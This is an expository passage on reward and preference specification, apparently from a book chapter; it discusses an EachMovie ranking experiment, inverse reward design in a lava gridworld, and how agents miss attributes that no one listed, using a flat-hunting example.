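They tested the method on EachMovie, a collection of film ratings on a six-point scale. The collection contained no general statements, so they ran a rule-learning program on each user's ratings and treated its rules as the user's statements. One rule was a preference for 1980s thrillers over horror films that weren't classics. For the 45 users with the most ratings, they measured how often the resulting function put two differently rated films in the wrong order. Guessing would be wrong half the time. Functions that allowed large combinations were wrong about 27 per cent of the time, close to the 24 per cent error rate of the rules themselves, which didn't have to form a ranking. Functions limited to small combinations did much worse when there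 were many statements. Comparisons between individual films also gave worse results than general statements. Solving for 64 general statements took less than a tenth of a second.

The experiment is good evidence that the method turns accurate general statements into a sensible ranking. But the statements came from a program with access to the user's ratings, so the experiment doesn't show that people would supply them.

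The method can also handle contradictory statements by letting the function violate some constraints at a penalty. The program then returns a ranking even when the user has made a mistake, so it should still report the contradiction.

### The written reward as evidence

Least commitment keeps a weight at 0 when nobody has said anything about it. This can be dangerous for an agent in the physical world, because a reward of 0 for lava gives the agent no reason to avoid crossing it. Inverse reward design, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017, treats the reward function a designer wrote as evidence about the one she intended, not as the objective itself.

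The method assumes that she wrote a reward that works well in the environments she had in mind. Let $w$ be the intended reward, $\tilde w$ the written one, and $U_w(\tilde w)$ the score, according to $w$, of the behaviour that $\tilde w$ produces in those environments. Then

$$P(\tilde w \mid w) \propto e^{\beta\, U_w(\tilde w)},$$

where a larger $\beta$ means a more reliable designer. Bayes' rule turns this into a probability for each possible intended reward.

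If there was no lava in those environments, she would have written the same reward whatever value she intended for lava, so the written reward gives no evidence about that value. If −10, 0 and 10 were equally likely beforehand, they still are. A robot that plans for the worst of these values will go two steps out of its way to avoid the lava, even though the written reward favours the short cut.

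In the main experiment, the designer's grid maps had dirt, grass and a target, while the test maps also had lava. A robot that took the written reward literally often crossed the lava. A robot that considered a sample of possible intended rewards and chose the route with the best worst-case score crossed it far less often. This advantage remained in a harder version where the robot received raw sensor readings instead of terrain labels. As with minimax regret, comparing scores across rewards requires a common scale, so the researchers had to fix a common zero point. The method also makes the robot avoid harmless things, such as a carpet, if they are unfamiliar.

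Later work has mostly tried to collect more evidence so that the agent needs less caution. Ellis Ratner and colleagues' 2018 method lets designers write a separate reward for each environment and infers a common reward from them. Also in 2018, Sören Mindermann and colleagues had the program ask the designer to choose between candidate rewards, which it selected to make her answer informative. Jerry He and Anca Dragan's 2021 method, tested on a simplified driving task, proposes new environments that are edge cases for the current reward, so the designer meets them before the agent does. These environments have the same purpose as the question about the dirty kitchen.

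### The attribute that nobody listed

The robot could at least detect lava. A flat-hunter with a dog is worse off if her agent's database records size, location, balcony and rent, but not whether the landlord accepts pets. She states her preferences over those four attributes and doesn't think to mention the dog.

Her specification passes every check, even though none of the four columns records whether pets are allowed. Her statements are consistent, and she approves the derived comparisons because when she reads "a large central flat with a balcony for $1,400" she imagines one where she can live with her dog. No question can separate two readings by mentioning pets, since both readings use only those four columns. Two flats that differ only in their rules on pets have the same utility on every reading, so neither has any regret relative to the other. Domshlak and Joachims's combinations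 include every criterion that the listed values can express, but none of these criteria concerns pets. Inverse reward design can represent uncertainty about a feature's weight only if the feature is in the agent's description of the world.

The agent's own search can make the problem worse. Suppose 100 flats meet all her requirements, but five are above a nightclub, which the specification doesn't mention and the database doesn't record either. If the nightclub lowers the rent of those five to $1,100 and the rest rent for at least $1,400, an agent that prefers lower rents will always choose one of the five, although only one flat in twenty has this fault.

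Looking at real options can help a user notice what is missing from her specification. McGeachie (2007), in *The Local Geometry of Multiattribute Tradeoff Preferences*, imagines a laptop buyer who begins by comparing price and speed. After seeing the expensive machines on his agent's list, he adds that weight matters more than price, and later he realises that he must also choose a screen size. The agent can use these preferences only because it has data on weight and screen size. If he cared about fan noise, he wouldn't see it on the list, and the agent couldn't use that preference even if he stated it.

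The agent can also watch for decisions that its attributes can't explain. If the flat-hunter accepts one flat and firmly rejects another with identical entries in all four columns, no change to the weights or the formulas will explain the difference. She may have changed her mind, but more likely the database lacks a column, so the agent should ask her why. It gets this evidence only if she sees photographs, visits the flats or reads the lease, so it should reserve a flat and let her look before it signs anything.
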